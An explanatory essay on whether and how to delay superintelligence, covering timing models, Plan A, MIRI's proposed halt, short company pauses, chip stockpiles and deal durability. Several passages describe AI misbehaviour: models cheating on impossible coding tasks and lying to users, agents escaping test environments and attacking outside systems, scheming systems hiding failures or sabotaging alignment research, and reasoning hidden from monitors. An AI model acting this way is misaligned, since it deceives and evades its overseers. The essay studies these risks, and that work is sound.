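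Other new technologies could be much more dangerous. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other future dangers add up to about 8% over a century, close to his 10% for AI. Spread evenly, that is 0.08% a year, still far less than one percentage point. But the danger might not be spread evenly, and an aligned superintelligence would be most valuable if it arrived before somebody developed a technology that could destroy humanity. McAleese therefore favoured slowing all such technologies while speeding up research on protection against them.

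One reader doubted that research could keep cutting the risk by one percentage point every year, because going from 2% to 1% would probably take much longer than going from 50% to 49% unless the number of researchers grew exponentially. McAleese had assumed that a growing field and more relevant research would make up for diminishing returns, but he conceded that he might have underestimated them.

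The shape of the decline matters a lot over long periods. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by one percentage point a year, it reaches zero after 50 years. If it starts falling at the same speed but the decline is proportional to the remaining risk, *k* is 2%, and the risk is still 18% after 50 years. In this version, falling from 2% to 1% alone takes about 35 years. Over three years, however, the risk in the two versions differs by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the objection affects proposals to wait for decades much more than proposals to wait for a few years.

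### Objections to counting only people now alive

Bostrom's models give no weight to the loss of all future generations through extinction, beyond its effect on people alive today. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's future on a slim hope of immortality. Others objected that people alive today care about what happens after they die, including whether their children have good lives and whether humanity survives, so even a view that counts only existing people should include these concerns.

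One commenter replied that people's behaviour shows little concern for the distant future, and cited survey research in which people didn't regard human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. But people don't have to care very much about future generations for the best wait to grow longer. Another commenter recalculated Bostrom's waiting times for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for everyone who might live later. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes 10% of it each year, the best wait is eight months for people who think only of themselves and eleven years for people willing to make that sacrifice. The longer wait lowers their life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008 and the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. Every wait in Bostrom's basic table becomes at least four years longer.

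Critics also object to the amount of risk that remains at the best launch date. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, people in the basic model launch after about nine years, when there is still a 32% chance that everyone dies. A longer wait reduces that chance considerably but also reduces the life expectancy of people now alive:

| Wait | Risk at launch | Life expectancy of people now alive |
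|---|---|---|
| 9 years | 32% | 774 years |
| 30 years | 11% | About 610 years |
| 50 years | 4% | About 410 years |

All three figures are more than ten times the present 40 years. But they are averages, and more than half of the people now alive would die during the 30-year wait.

The critic who made this objection compared the launch with a plan to kill 32% of people for certain so that the rest could live far longer. Bostrom's basic model treats the two as equally good, because the average person gains the same number of years. Most people would consider the plan monstrous. Yet if they care at all about future generations, they should think the launch is worse, because if it fails, no one survives to have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing people deliberately may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that the plan would produce a very unequal outcome, which some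 people think is bad in itself.

Others thought Bostrom gave too little attention to ways of saving lives without superintelligence. If ordinary medical research could greatly slow ageing within a few decades, a much longer wait could be reasonable. Bostrom calculates the effect of such a breakthrough but doesn't estimate how likely it is, and the original paper doesn't consider preserving people's brains after death. In the discussion, he agreed that progress on either would strengthen the case for longer waits, but he thought medical progress on ageing had been slow and brain preservation would be hard to popularise.

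His main reply to the critics is that he never meant the models to settle when to launch AI. The paper deliberately sets aside future generations, and he thinks the person-affecting view may deserve some weight but doesn't endorse it as the whole of ethics. He also advises readers not to take the exact numbers too seriously. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, because nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives and a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. He also denies that the 97% in his first calculation is an acceptable risk.

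He nevertheless sums up a possible practical lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then be ready to slow down before using it fully. If the only aim is to avoid extinction, as in Binder's model, the case for slowing down at the end still holds, but the case for hurrying to AGI does not. For example, if the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year and early research removes 5% of the AI risk each year, delaying the dangerous system is worthwhile until the AI risk has fallen to about 2%.

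## What alignment researchers could do with extra years

A delay reduces takeover risk only if researchers use the time well, and people who want a delay have very different plans for it. They disagree about how capable AI systems should become before development stops, which determines the systems researchers could study and the systems that could help with the research.

### A slow decade under Plan A

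Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, would use the time to build AI systems that can solve alignment themselves. According to Axios' *First look* (9 July 2026), the thinking behind the plan is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

In Astral Codex Ten's account, the two governments set a shared limit on AI capabilities and start raising it at the same rate in both countries in the early 2030s. Researchers would have roughly five years with systems about as able as the most gifted humans, between the pause in the mid-2030s and handoff around 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that they could take longer if they hadn't solved alignment by then.

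Kokotajlo described how the research might go, starting with control. Several AIs trained by other companies watch everything an AI does, while separate teams train AIs to misbehave without getting caught and use each undetected case to improve the monitoring. He thinks this can work for human-level systems, because a human expert can still look at a piece of work and say what the right behaviour would have been.

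Researchers then try to make the monitored systems honest. Companies already do some of this work, but in a hurry. For example, some coding exercises they use in training have no proper solution, so a model can earn its reward only by cheating. Companies look for these exercises and remove them, but in a race they miss some. With more time they could clean the data properly, change a training method, see how the model's behaviour changes and try again. Kokotajlo thinks "a couple years and huge investment" could produce expert-level systems that really are honest, along with textbooks explaining how training made them honest.

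Nobody could prove that these systems would stay honest in untested situations or build honest successors. The systems would therefore work on that problem themselves, perhaps by designing a new kind of AI whose behaviour people can prove in advance. Kokotajlo finds it plausible that they would succeed in a few years. He imagines them thinking at 100 times human speed, which would fit 500 years of sequential thinking into five years. That might be enough time even for a long series of steps that each depend on the one before, unless the steps need slow experiments.

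Extra time would also let developers choose safer designs that are less efficient. Present AI systems do much of their reasoning in written text. They rely on this text to keep track of their thinking during long tasks, so it is hard for them to pursue a complicated plot without leaving evidence. A possible alternative, called neuralese, would replace the text with internal representations that people can't read. If neuralese were five times as efficient, a company in a race would find it hard not to use it. Under Plan A, developers could keep using readable text and make up for the inefficiency with more chips. Kokotajlo thinks they could make up for even a tenfold loss of efficiency within a year or two, because computing power would grow so fast. However, Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that the accumulated chips would make a broken deal more dangerous.

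Plan A also requires developers to publish their research, including their training methods. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this because people could learn which practices are dangerous and stop using them. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic worried that people could use the published techniques to make freely available models more dangerous. Another participant pointed out that the chance to publish attracts researchers, so openness might speed up capability research too. According to that participant, Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, found the point compelling and agreed that slowing down new algorithms would mostly be up to regulators.

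Under the split mentioned in the 80,000 Hours interview, companies would have to use 80% of their computing power for customers, leaving 20% for research and development of every kind. This is separate from the AI Futures Project's proposed minimum share for safety research. If safety work got 6% of that 20%, the proportion Anthropic reported for its own research computing power in July 2026, it would have 1.2% of the total. If it got half, it would have 10%. A limit on research therefore slows capabilities but doesn't guarantee much alignment work.

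### A halt before dangerous systems exist

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubts that researchers would ever get honest, expert-level AIs to help them. Kokotajlo, who has discussed Plan A with people there, understands them to expect that decision-makers would first approve AI systems that only seemed aligned.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out MIRI's alternative, a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades. The agreement would ban any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ basic arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. People could keep using existing models.

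Scher and colleagues want development to stop before anyone trains a system that could automate AI research. Once such a system exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it and everyone who trains new models. The system could also discover more efficient algorithms, making limits on hardware less effective. Since nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, a government that waits for the last safe moment might miss it.

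Scher and colleagues also doubt that developers can rely on AI to do the alignment research. Early human-level systems might not be able to solve the problem quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance, but building them carries a greater risk of catastrophe. In both cases, the systems would have to be aligned already, or their overseers would have to get useful work out of them despite their misalignment. Scher and colleagues consider both possibilities unlikely on the face of it, and think it would be hard to be justifiably confident of either.

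They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Because nobody knows how hard alignment is, they would prepare for a long halt and let world leaders shorten it. Leaders might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had spent years successfully solving problems and experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. It isn't clear how experts could agree on that if researchers had tested the methods only on much weaker systems.

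The agreement might also obstruct some of the research it is meant to make time for. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need official approval and could use only approved methods. A researcher who invented a new way to train models to be honest couldn't test it at that scale until the authorities approved it. Theoretical work would largely avoid this problem. One supporter of a ban wrote in the discussion of Plan A that computing power is basically useless for the theoretical research they trust most, and will probably remain so for a few decades.

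### Making people more intelligent

People could also use a halt lasting decades to make humans more intelligent, which one participant in the discussion of Plan A argued would be the purpose of a longer halt. For all the participant knew, people today might be further from understanding how to align AI than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. If so, a few more years of work by people no more intelligent than today's researchers might achieve very little.

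The participant then imagined a world in which everyone was three standard deviations less intelligent, which is 45 points on a typical IQ scale. Those people would probably never notice the danger of superintelligence, even if they managed to build it. People three standard deviations more intelligent than us might see options that nobody sees now. On this view, it's a mistake for present humans to make an irreversible decision about superintelligence, just as it would be for someone who is drunk or tired.

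Kokotajlo replied that he considers this less important than its supporters do. The world could also become better prepared in other ways, such as through better public reasoning or reliable lie detectors. More intelligent people might build superintelligence faster, and he noted that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic already have very high IQs. He thought it almost impossible to raise the whole world's intelligence by three standard deviations within 30 years, and very unlikely even within 60.

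On the participant's argument, a few thousand exceptionally able researchers might be enough, so not everyone would have to change. Another participant, who works on the subject, thought that editing adults' genes would need big breakthroughs, but that genetic changes passed on to children were quite likely to become possible within a couple of decades. If the first such children were born around 2045 and became researchers at 25, they wouldn't start work until around 2070.

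AI might provide a faster route. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises rough research notes by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, discusses whole brain emulation, in which a computer runs a copy of a human mind. Greenblatt and Larsen guess, with "very low confidence", that this could take three to five years if powerful AI systems did most of the work, and that it might cost trillions of dollars. However, this route would require people to build and control the kind of AI that MIRI wants to prevent.

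### A year or two, or only a few months

Dario Amodei made a much more modest request in September 2026, asking for an "extra year or two" to advance alignment. Employees also called for more time that year, in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*.

A year or two might be enough for some of the work in Plan A, such as cleaning training data and improving monitoring. Kokotajlo doubts that it is enough for the whole problem. When asked whether a few months would be enough, he answered that most things take longer than that. He expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes to restart a training run with a different design, so the delays would add up. Developers also can't rely on correcting failures as they appear, because a scheming system would hide some of them.

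Greenblatt and Larsen describe a more detailed plan for a short pause in their notes. They assume that a responsible company has a lead of between one month and a year. The company would keep improving its AI until it was capable enough to take over both AI research and safety work, provided it was also aligned. The company would then stop and spend most of its lead making the AI trustworthy. It would save some of the lead for after the handoff, so that the AI systems could work on their successors without rushing.

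The main reason to pause so late is that more capable AI can do more of the safety work. Researchers can also study a system much closer to the ones that will eventually be dangerous. But the plan is risky because the company has to control its AI until the pause. According to the notes, an AI takeover is arguably still the most likely outcome because so little time is available.

A company might do better to slow down earlier if it expects to lose control before the planned stopping point, or if its rivals depend on stealing its models. A Chinese company that advances mainly by copying stolen American models would slow down when the American company did, so the American company could wait without losing much of its lead.

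Some people who accept handing safety work to AI want a longer interval. The goal of one proposal, on the forum page for *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety would require, is more than three years between AI that can replace human experts and any need to build substantially superhuman AI. That is far longer than the company in Greenblatt and Larsen's notes would have, and longer than Amodei's year or two.

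### The company pauses of 2026

AI companies have so far tried only very short delays. OpenAI paused training in August and again in September 2026, and Anthropic has delayed pre-training until at least January. The companies acted after a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments or attacked outside systems.

Much of Anthropic's work during its delay was on security, but its improvements to training data resemble the early research in Plan A. Even a short pause can therefore give a company time for alignment work it would otherwise put off.

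However, these pauses provide little evidence about what researchers could do with several years. An engineer can often fix a security flaw and check the repair within days, and a hundred teams can do this at the same time. Researchers may need a series of experiments to find out whether a training method removes hidden goals. If each experiment takes three months, they couldn't finish even one during a six-week pause, but they could finish eight during a two-year delay.

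No one appears to have published a measurement of how much any of these pauses reduced misalignment. A company could produce one by running the same secret tests on a model trained before the pause and one trained after it. Even then, any improvement might come from work the company would have done anyway. A long delay might go worse than the short ones did, because staff and leaders could lose their sense of urgency once the incidents were no longer recent.

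### How much research weaker systems allow

The choice between an early halt and a late pause depends largely on how much alignment research people can do before dangerous systems exist.

| Proposal | Most capable systems available for research | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | Those that exist when the halt begins | Theory and research on weaker systems are enough |
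| Plan A | About as able as top human experts | People can control and align these systems, which can then align superintelligence |
| Late pause of a few months | Able to take over AI research and safety work | The remaining alignment work takes only months |

*The Checklist* argues for working with the most capable systems, because an AI developer's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology and a developer that falls behind would lose most of its opportunity to contribute. A company that earns its money from frontier models has a financial interest in believing this, but the argument could still be correct.

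In 2026, Chen and colleagues found that some alignment methods carry over to more capable systems. Methods that AI agents developed on a small model also worked on models several times larger. That is a fairly small increase in size, though, and the agents knew which misbehaviour they were trying to correct.

Methods for keeping chatbots honest worked less well on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Scher and colleagues note that current models, especially reasoning models, tend to exploit flaws in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 still tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks. A researcher who had studied only older chatbots might not have foreseen how serious the problem would become once developers trained models on many difficult tasks.

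The difference between these cases fits Kokotajlo's suspicion that more of the danger comes from changes in how developers build AI than from making the same kind of model larger. If he is right, how much early research remains useful depends partly on the rules during a delay. Methods for monitoring written reasoning would keep their value under an agreement that held developers to familiar designs, but years of work on them could become almost worthless if developers switched to neuralese.

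Some problems, such as the ability to recognise tests, may appear only in capable systems, even if their designs are familiar. Researchers can train a weak model to hide a goal and then try to find that goal, but a more capable system might hide its goals in ways they didn't think of. Work on weaker systems is therefore more useful for building monitoring tools and correcting known faults than for deciding whether a much more capable model is scheming.

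An example with invented numbers shows how the comparison depends on how much early research remains useful and how much AI speeds up later research. Suppose 30% of the research from a ten-year early halt remains useful for dangerous systems, which gives three years of useful work. A one-year late pause would produce the same amount if researchers could study the dangerous system itself and AI help made them three times as fast. If 60% of the early research remained useful, the halt would produce twice as much as the pause. If AI instead made researchers 30 times as fast, the pause would produce 30 years of useful work, compared with at most ten from the halt.

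But the late pause produces nothing useful if the AI systems sabotage the research or take over before researchers finish it. People who trust AI systems to help with alignment should therefore prefer to wait until the systems are capable, while people who don't should want to stop earlier, even if much of the early research turns out to be useless.

### More time to train and fund researchers

Extra years also give the field time to grow. If the roughly 600 technical safety researchers of 2025 kept increasing by 26% a year, they would complete about 5,000 researcher-years in five years and 12,400 in eight. The three extra years would multiply the total by about 2.5, compared with 1.6 if the field stayed the same size.

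In the earlier illustration, the three extra years would raise the chance of success by almost 10 percentage points for a growing field, compared with 5 points for a team of constant size. The larger gain assumes that the new researchers don't duplicate one another's work. With a duplication exponent of 0.5, it falls to about 7 points.

Delays are especially valuable for people who are still training. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 and finishes in 2032 would be too late if dangerous systems arrived in 2031. A three-year delay would give the student two years to work on alignment before those systems arrived. Extra years would also give organisations time to use the large grants they received in 2026 to hire people.

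This argument is weaker if AI takes longer to arrive for ordinary technical reasons. Machine learning research has grown almost as fast as safety research since 2023, so the number of people working on capabilities would probably grow during a longer wait too. A deliberate delay can increase alignment's share of research by limiting capability work while alignment research continues to grow. But that growth might not last, because alignment research depends heavily on one donor, and students might choose other subjects if a long halt made AI seem less urgent.

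A halt could also lead more researchers to work on alignment. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research their proposed agreement would prohibit. If there were 20,000 and one in ten moved to alignment, the field would gain 2,000 people, more than three times the number who worked in technical AI safety in 2025.

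## What could cancel the benefit of a delay

A delay may give alignment researchers much less time than planned. Rivals can catch up while a cautious developer waits, chips and algorithms can improve in the meantime, and an international agreement can collapse. Some of these problems shorten the delay, and others speed up the takeoff that follows.

### Rivals that keep going

A company that stops alone gains only as much time as its lead over the nearest company that carries on. If the three leading companies stop together, they gain their lead over the fourth. The same applies to countries. In an August 2026 podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Daniel Kokotajlo put the American companies' lead over China at "something like six months". *Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), an online critique of *AI 2040*, puts it at perhaps eight months.

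Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leave even less time. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that they trail the best models by about four months. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the difference between four months and eight probably comes more from how people measure the gap than from anything specific to China.

A rival takes longer to catch up if its progress depends on copying the leader. Suppose American companies stopped improving their models. A Chinese company six months behind would catch up in six months at its usual pace. But if half its progress had come from copying American models, it would slow to half speed and need a year.

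The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument for regulating American companies before reaching a deal with China. According to Hamamoto, the project points out in its August 2026 proposals that if the American frontier advanced more slowly, Chinese companies would have fewer strong models to distil (train their own models on the outputs of) and there would be fewer advanced algorithms to leak. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret a plot in which nothing important happens before the deal, because domestic rules could be easier to pass and could make a deal more likely.

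However, a short lead limits how strict domestic rules can be. One of the August proposals would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. A Chinese company six months behind could automate its research with its newest model, which would be about three months more advanced than the one American researchers were allowed to use. The rule would then slow the leader more than its rival, unless the rival depends on copying.

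A company may also refuse to commit to a pause. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models. The version that took effect in February 2026 no longer commits Anthropic to pausing when it lacks a significant lead. Anthropic still chose to delay pre-training later that year, so a pause is still possible, but nobody can count on one when the company lacks such a lead.

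### Chips that accumulate while developers wait

Even a deal that includes every serious rival can lead to a faster takeoff if it fails. Plan A slows down software but lets the world's supply of chips keep growing, partly because extra chips make safer designs practical. Forethought calls the accumulated chips "dry tinder". If the deal fails, AI systems that do research will have far more computing power than they would have had without a deal, so takeoff will be much faster.

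The AI Futures Project expects computing power to grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033. That is a total increase of about 125 times, which Forethought rounds to 100. One more year at that rate and then six years of about 60% annual growth would multiply it by another 80 or so, which also rounds to 100. By 2040, the world would have about 10,000 times as much computing power as in 2030.

If each tenfold increase makes takeoff *s* times faster, then multiplying computing power by *C* makes it faster by:

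speed-up = *s*^(log₁₀ *C*)

Forethought uses *s* = 5, a value from the AI Futures Project. At that value, a takeoff beginning in 2033 would be 25 (5²) times faster than one beginning in 2030, and a takeoff beginning in 2040 would be about 600 (5⁴) times faster. Kokotajlo guessed a lower value on the Lawfare podcast, about 3 for each tenfold increase.

A commenter on Forethought's essay objected that even the lower speeds don't account for steps that take a fixed amount of time. If researchers have to wait a week for the result of an attempt, more chips won't shorten that week. To allow for this, the last column below assumes that 5% of a one-year takeoff, or about 18 days, can't be sped up.

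| When the deal fails | Computing power compared with 2030 | Length of takeoff if *s* is 5 | Length if *s* is 3 | Length if *s* is 5 and 18 days are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Same | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 41 days | 32 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4.5 days | 19 days |

The commenter's objection matters most for a late failure, where accounting for it lengthens the estimated takeoff from 14 hours to almost three weeks. But every takeoff in the lower two rows is still much too fast for careful human oversight. If takeoff involves ten new generations of AI and a safety team needs a week to examine each, the team needs ten weeks, but even the slowest of these takeoffs lasts less than six weeks.

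AI systems that work on safety would speed up too. If they kept the same share of the chips, they could do roughly as much research per step in capabilities as in a slower takeoff. A faster takeoff would mainly leave less time for work that doesn't speed up, such as human review and slow experiments.

Banned algorithms would accumulate along with chips. An international body would decide which of the algorithms published under Plan A are too dangerous to use, and a country that broke the deal could start using all the banned ones immediately. The number of companies and countries with enough chips for a dangerous takeoff also grows during the 2030s, so more of them could break the deal.

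Whether this makes the deal a mistake depends on how dangerous the world would be without it. Suppose a race carries a takeover risk of *r*, a deal that holds carries *a*, and a deal that collapses carries *b*. The deal lowers the total risk as long as its chance of collapse is less than (*r* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*). Here are two people with invented estimates:

| | Risk in a race | Risk if the deal holds | Risk if the deal collapses | Highest acceptable chance of collapse |
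|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 75% | 15% | 90% | 80% |
| Optimist | 10% | 5% | 50% | 11% |

The pessimist, for whom a race is already almost as dangerous as a collapse, should accept even a very fragile deal, while the optimist should accept only a deal that is nearly certain to last. Forethought makes the same point about someone who thinks a chip shortage would prevent a fast takeoff, because on that view the deal could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist.

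Domestic rules can create a smaller stockpile. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that the leading companies use around half their computing power for AI research and development, and proposed cutting this to about 10%. The freed chips would go to customers and safety work, but a company could switch them back if the rule ended. Its research would then immediately have five times as much computing power and, on the estimates above, go two to three times as fast.

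### Whether the planners could disable the chips

The planners' reply is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which every new data centre would have a switch that either the United States or China could use to destroy it. In case somebody sabotages the switches, the United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them. Forethought adds that the chips would need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working.

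If the deal collapsed, both countries would go back to roughly the computing power they had when it began. Kokotajlo argues that frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway. Switches would let them remove the chips with less risk of starting a world war.

But someone first has to notice that the other side has cheated. Suppose inspectors need two days to detect a violation and leaders need three more to agree on a response. According to the table above, a takeoff in 2033 would still have at least ten days to run after those five days. A takeoff in 2040 would already have finished under either value of *s*, and leaders would have time to act only if it took the fixed 18 days. So the reply works reasonably well if takeoff contains slow steps that chips can't speed up, and badly if it doesn't.

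Violations may also be hard to recognise. Early-warning radar can detect a nuclear missile launch, and each side knows that the other can see it. *Is it Actually a Deal?* compares a violation of an AI deal to a launch that only a panel of quarrelling experts could confirm. A government could also use the switch for unrelated reasons, for example because it thought its rival's economy depended more on chips than its own did.

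Forethought worries most about whether leaders would use the switches at all. A nuclear power holds back from attacking because it expects retaliation. Similarly, if the United States cheated, China might not destroy American data centres because the United States would then destroy China's. The Americans could also copy their model and algorithms elsewhere before the switch worked, in which case China would have wrecked both economies without regaining its position.

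Destroying data centres wouldn't be enough either. If the chip factories survived, a country could quickly replace what it had lost, and by the 2030s robots could quickly rebuild the factories. The deal would therefore also have to put factories and robots where the rival could destroy them, and a president who enforced it would destroy most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to relax export controls on its chips, and the pressure against destroying the chips would be far greater.

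Forethought suggests that AI systems could bomb data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would prevent hesitation, but it would give AI systems control of weapons while nobody knows how to tell whether they are trustworthy. A false alarm could also cause the destruction the deal is meant to deter.

Another solution is for countries to ban new chip factories and large data centres, then slowly improve AI through better software. Forethought leans towards starting this way because governments can allow more chips later, but would struggle to persuade anyone to destroy chips they already own. But researchers would have to get more out of smaller models, probably by using designs whose reasoning people can't read. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do.

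One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would go further and destroy the chip factories, the machines that print advanced chips and the equipment for building those machines. The commenter estimated that in a new race, it would then take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again, which would give governments time to revive the deal. Someone who appears to be one of the plan's authors replied that the idea was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but warned that 100,000 hidden chips might be decisive in a world with few others, though they wouldn't give a country much of an advantage under Plan A. The commenter thought spies would probably find a hidden project, and noted that most of its chips would break within about five years.

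### Algorithms that need fewer chips

Limits on data centres work only while dangerous AI needs a lot of chips. Researchers can keep inventing better algorithms during a delay, and one commenter in the same discussion feared that somebody would publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Inspectors could not then find everyone able to build it.

Another participant replied that roughly 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, meaning that the improvements help only people who already have a lot of computing power. The participant gave no source for the figure, but how long a delay can last depends heavily on whether the argument is right.

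The authors of Plan A expect that a secret project could obtain about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. Suppose those companies had just enough to build a dangerous system, and better algorithms cut the amount needed by a factor of three every year. The time until the secret project has enough is then log(30) / log(3), or about three years:

| Algorithmic progress available to the secret project | Years until it can build the dangerous system |
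|---|---|
| All of it, at the normal speed | 3 |
| All of it, at half speed | 6 |
| All of it, at a tenth of the speed | 31 |
| Only the tenth that works at small scale, at the normal speed | 31 |

In this example, a ten-year deal stops the secret project only if most progress depends on scale or if governments slow research by much more than half. The factor of three is an assumption, and a single breakthrough could also shorten the times in every row of the table.

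The planners think such a breakthrough is unlikely. In the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), someone who appears to be one of them argued that few radical new designs have worked with much less computing power than the leading models use. For example, people have long tried to copy the brain's design without success. The planners estimate about a 10% chance that a secret project will build AI better than the top human experts by 2040 without anyone noticing.

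Governments can try to slow the research itself, but one sceptic doubted they could slow it by more than half. In the sceptic's scenario, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a technique that makes its model slightly smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because of an environmental dispute over a data centre. By the time it raises the matter with India, companies in Europe and the United States have already copied the technique. A month later, a test suggests that models may be scheming more. The regulator takes another month to call the president, who has to decide whether this is worth a diplomatic crisis.

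The commenter who feared an efficient algorithm wanted much stricter rules. Only researchers with a security clearance could learn about advanced AI, and sharing that knowledge with anyone else would be a serious crime, as it is for details of nuclear weapons. Chinese and American researchers would work in each other's laboratories to check that both sides obeyed. Someone objected that if a laboratory found an extremely efficient algorithm, both governments would know about it, and either could run it in secret. The commenter agreed that this would be very bad and valued the rules mainly for the time they would gain.

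The indefinite halt that the AI Futures Project describes as an alternative would ban research into better algorithms. In the scenario, AI research becomes taboo among computer scientists and progress slows at least tenfold, according to Hamamoto. This slowdown corresponds to the third row of the table, where the secret project needs 31 years, but the scenario assumes that the taboo holds almost everywhere.

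### A ten-year deal that might fail

Even a good agreement might not last. Scott Alexander, who worked on Plan A, thinks the biggest risk is a deal that moves too slowly and collapses. Hamamoto reports that Alexander cites past nuclear agreements as precedents. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the arrangement expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

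Imagine a ten-year deal with a 10% chance of failing each year. To keep the calculation simple, suppose it can fail only at the end of a year. The first year is then certain, the second has a 90% chance of happening, the third has an 81% chance, and so on. The expected number of years is:

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹ = (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / 0.1 ≈ 6.5

The expected length of the delay falls to about 6.2 years if the deal can fail at any moment. Either way, the deal has only a 35% chance of lasting all ten years.

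| Chance of failure each year | Chance of lasting ten years | Expected years from a ten-year deal | Expected years from a thirty-year deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 9.1 | 22.7 |
| 5% | 60% | 8.0 | 15.7 |
| 10% | 35% | 6.5 | 9.6 |
| 20% | 11% | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Planning a halt of thirty years instead of ten adds only about three years to its expected length if the yearly chance of failure is 10%, but more than thirteen if it is 2%. A halt of several decades therefore needs a much more durable agreement than a ten-year halt. One supporter of a long halt thinks such an agreement might be possible because great powers could become friendlier, as France and Germany have since 1926.

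The planner who commented on Mowshowitz's article estimated a roughly 50% chance that Plan A will dissolve or be significantly degraded by 2040. If a badly weakened deal counts as a failure and the risk is the same each year for ten years, the chance of failure is a little under 7% a year, and the deal would last an expected 7.5 of those ten years.

The expected number of years can be misleading if researchers need a fixed amount of time. At 10% a year, a project that needs eight years has only a 48% chance of getting them. A deal that is equally likely to last two years or ten can have a good average length, but half the time it will be too short for the project.

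A failed deal also replaces a slow takeoff with a fast one, which shortens the takeoff by nearly a year. With a 65% chance of failure within ten years, the expected gain falls from 6.5 years to about 5.9. This is probably still too high, because a year spent with systems close to the dangerous ones may be worth more than an ordinary year of research.

The risk of failure will probably change over time. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, describes how the deal becomes more stable once people have reliable lie detectors, because a leader who plans to cheat needs an excuse for refusing a test. But according to the blog Bayesian Investor, AI will probably be weak at enforcing agreements in the early period, when the deal depends on it.

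The timing of the risk noticeably changes how long the deal can be expected to last. Suppose the chance of failure is 20% in each of the first three years and 5% in each of the next seven. The deal has a 36% chance of surviving the decade, about the same as before, but the expected number of years falls to 5.5. If the three high-risk years come at the end instead, the chance of survival is the same and the expected number rises to 7.7. But late failures would happen when the stock of chips was largest, so the takeoff that followed would be more dangerous.

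### The political costs

Critics also worry about what governments could do with the powers a delay would give them. Under Plan A, inspectors would have physical access to almost all the world's large data centres. *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this amounts to access to nearly everything people do, because by then people will use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns.

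The plan would let the equivalent of up to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips serve customers without keeping any record of their requests. Another 100 million could offer weaker privacy protection, and up to 100 billion could offer none. If countries used all of these chips, only about one in a million would offer full privacy. According to the critique, the plan also has an elaborate system for stopping countries from leaving the deal but nothing similar to stop a government from ending the privacy rules.

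One of the planners replied that surveillance would be worse without a deal, because a few companies in one or two countries would control the best AI and the public would know little about how they trained it. The planner also said that Plan A would still work with much more private use and without its ban on advanced open-weight models. Those changes would address part of the objection, but open-weight models would give secret projects a better starting point.

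Kokotajlo thinks that a delay would spread power. Rodriguez and Cox describe avoiding a concentration of power as one of the plan's main aims, along with solving alignment. On the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo said that even several leading AI companies could easily become a monopoly if they are all in one country, because its government could nationalise them. Published research would help companies in other countries catch up. It would also let courts and legislatures see whether a company or president had trained AI to serve a hidden agenda.

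A commenter on the critique doubted that the people in charge would choose this version, because for every plan that shares power, there is a nearly identical one that leaves power with those who carry it out. If the United States and China can agree to watch each other's data centres, they could also agree to drop the privacy rules. The planners don't have a complete answer, but the same objection applies to almost any proposal for governing AI, including one that leaves control with companies.

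Plan A would also narrow the United States' lead over China. Forethought notes that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China before the deal. By 2040, the United States would have 35% of the world's total and China 20%, and published research would let Chinese companies catch up on algorithms as well. If the deal then collapsed and nobody destroyed the new chips, China would have a much better chance of winning the race than before. Forethought thinks that could end with a single dictator ruling the world.

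Destroying the new chips would return China to about a tenth of America's computing power, but China would keep the algorithms and so be in a stronger position than before. Forethought still calls this objection "far from decisive", because it expects Plan A to reduce takeover risk by much more than it increases the danger of Chinese domination. Someone who thinks AI takeover is unlikely could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

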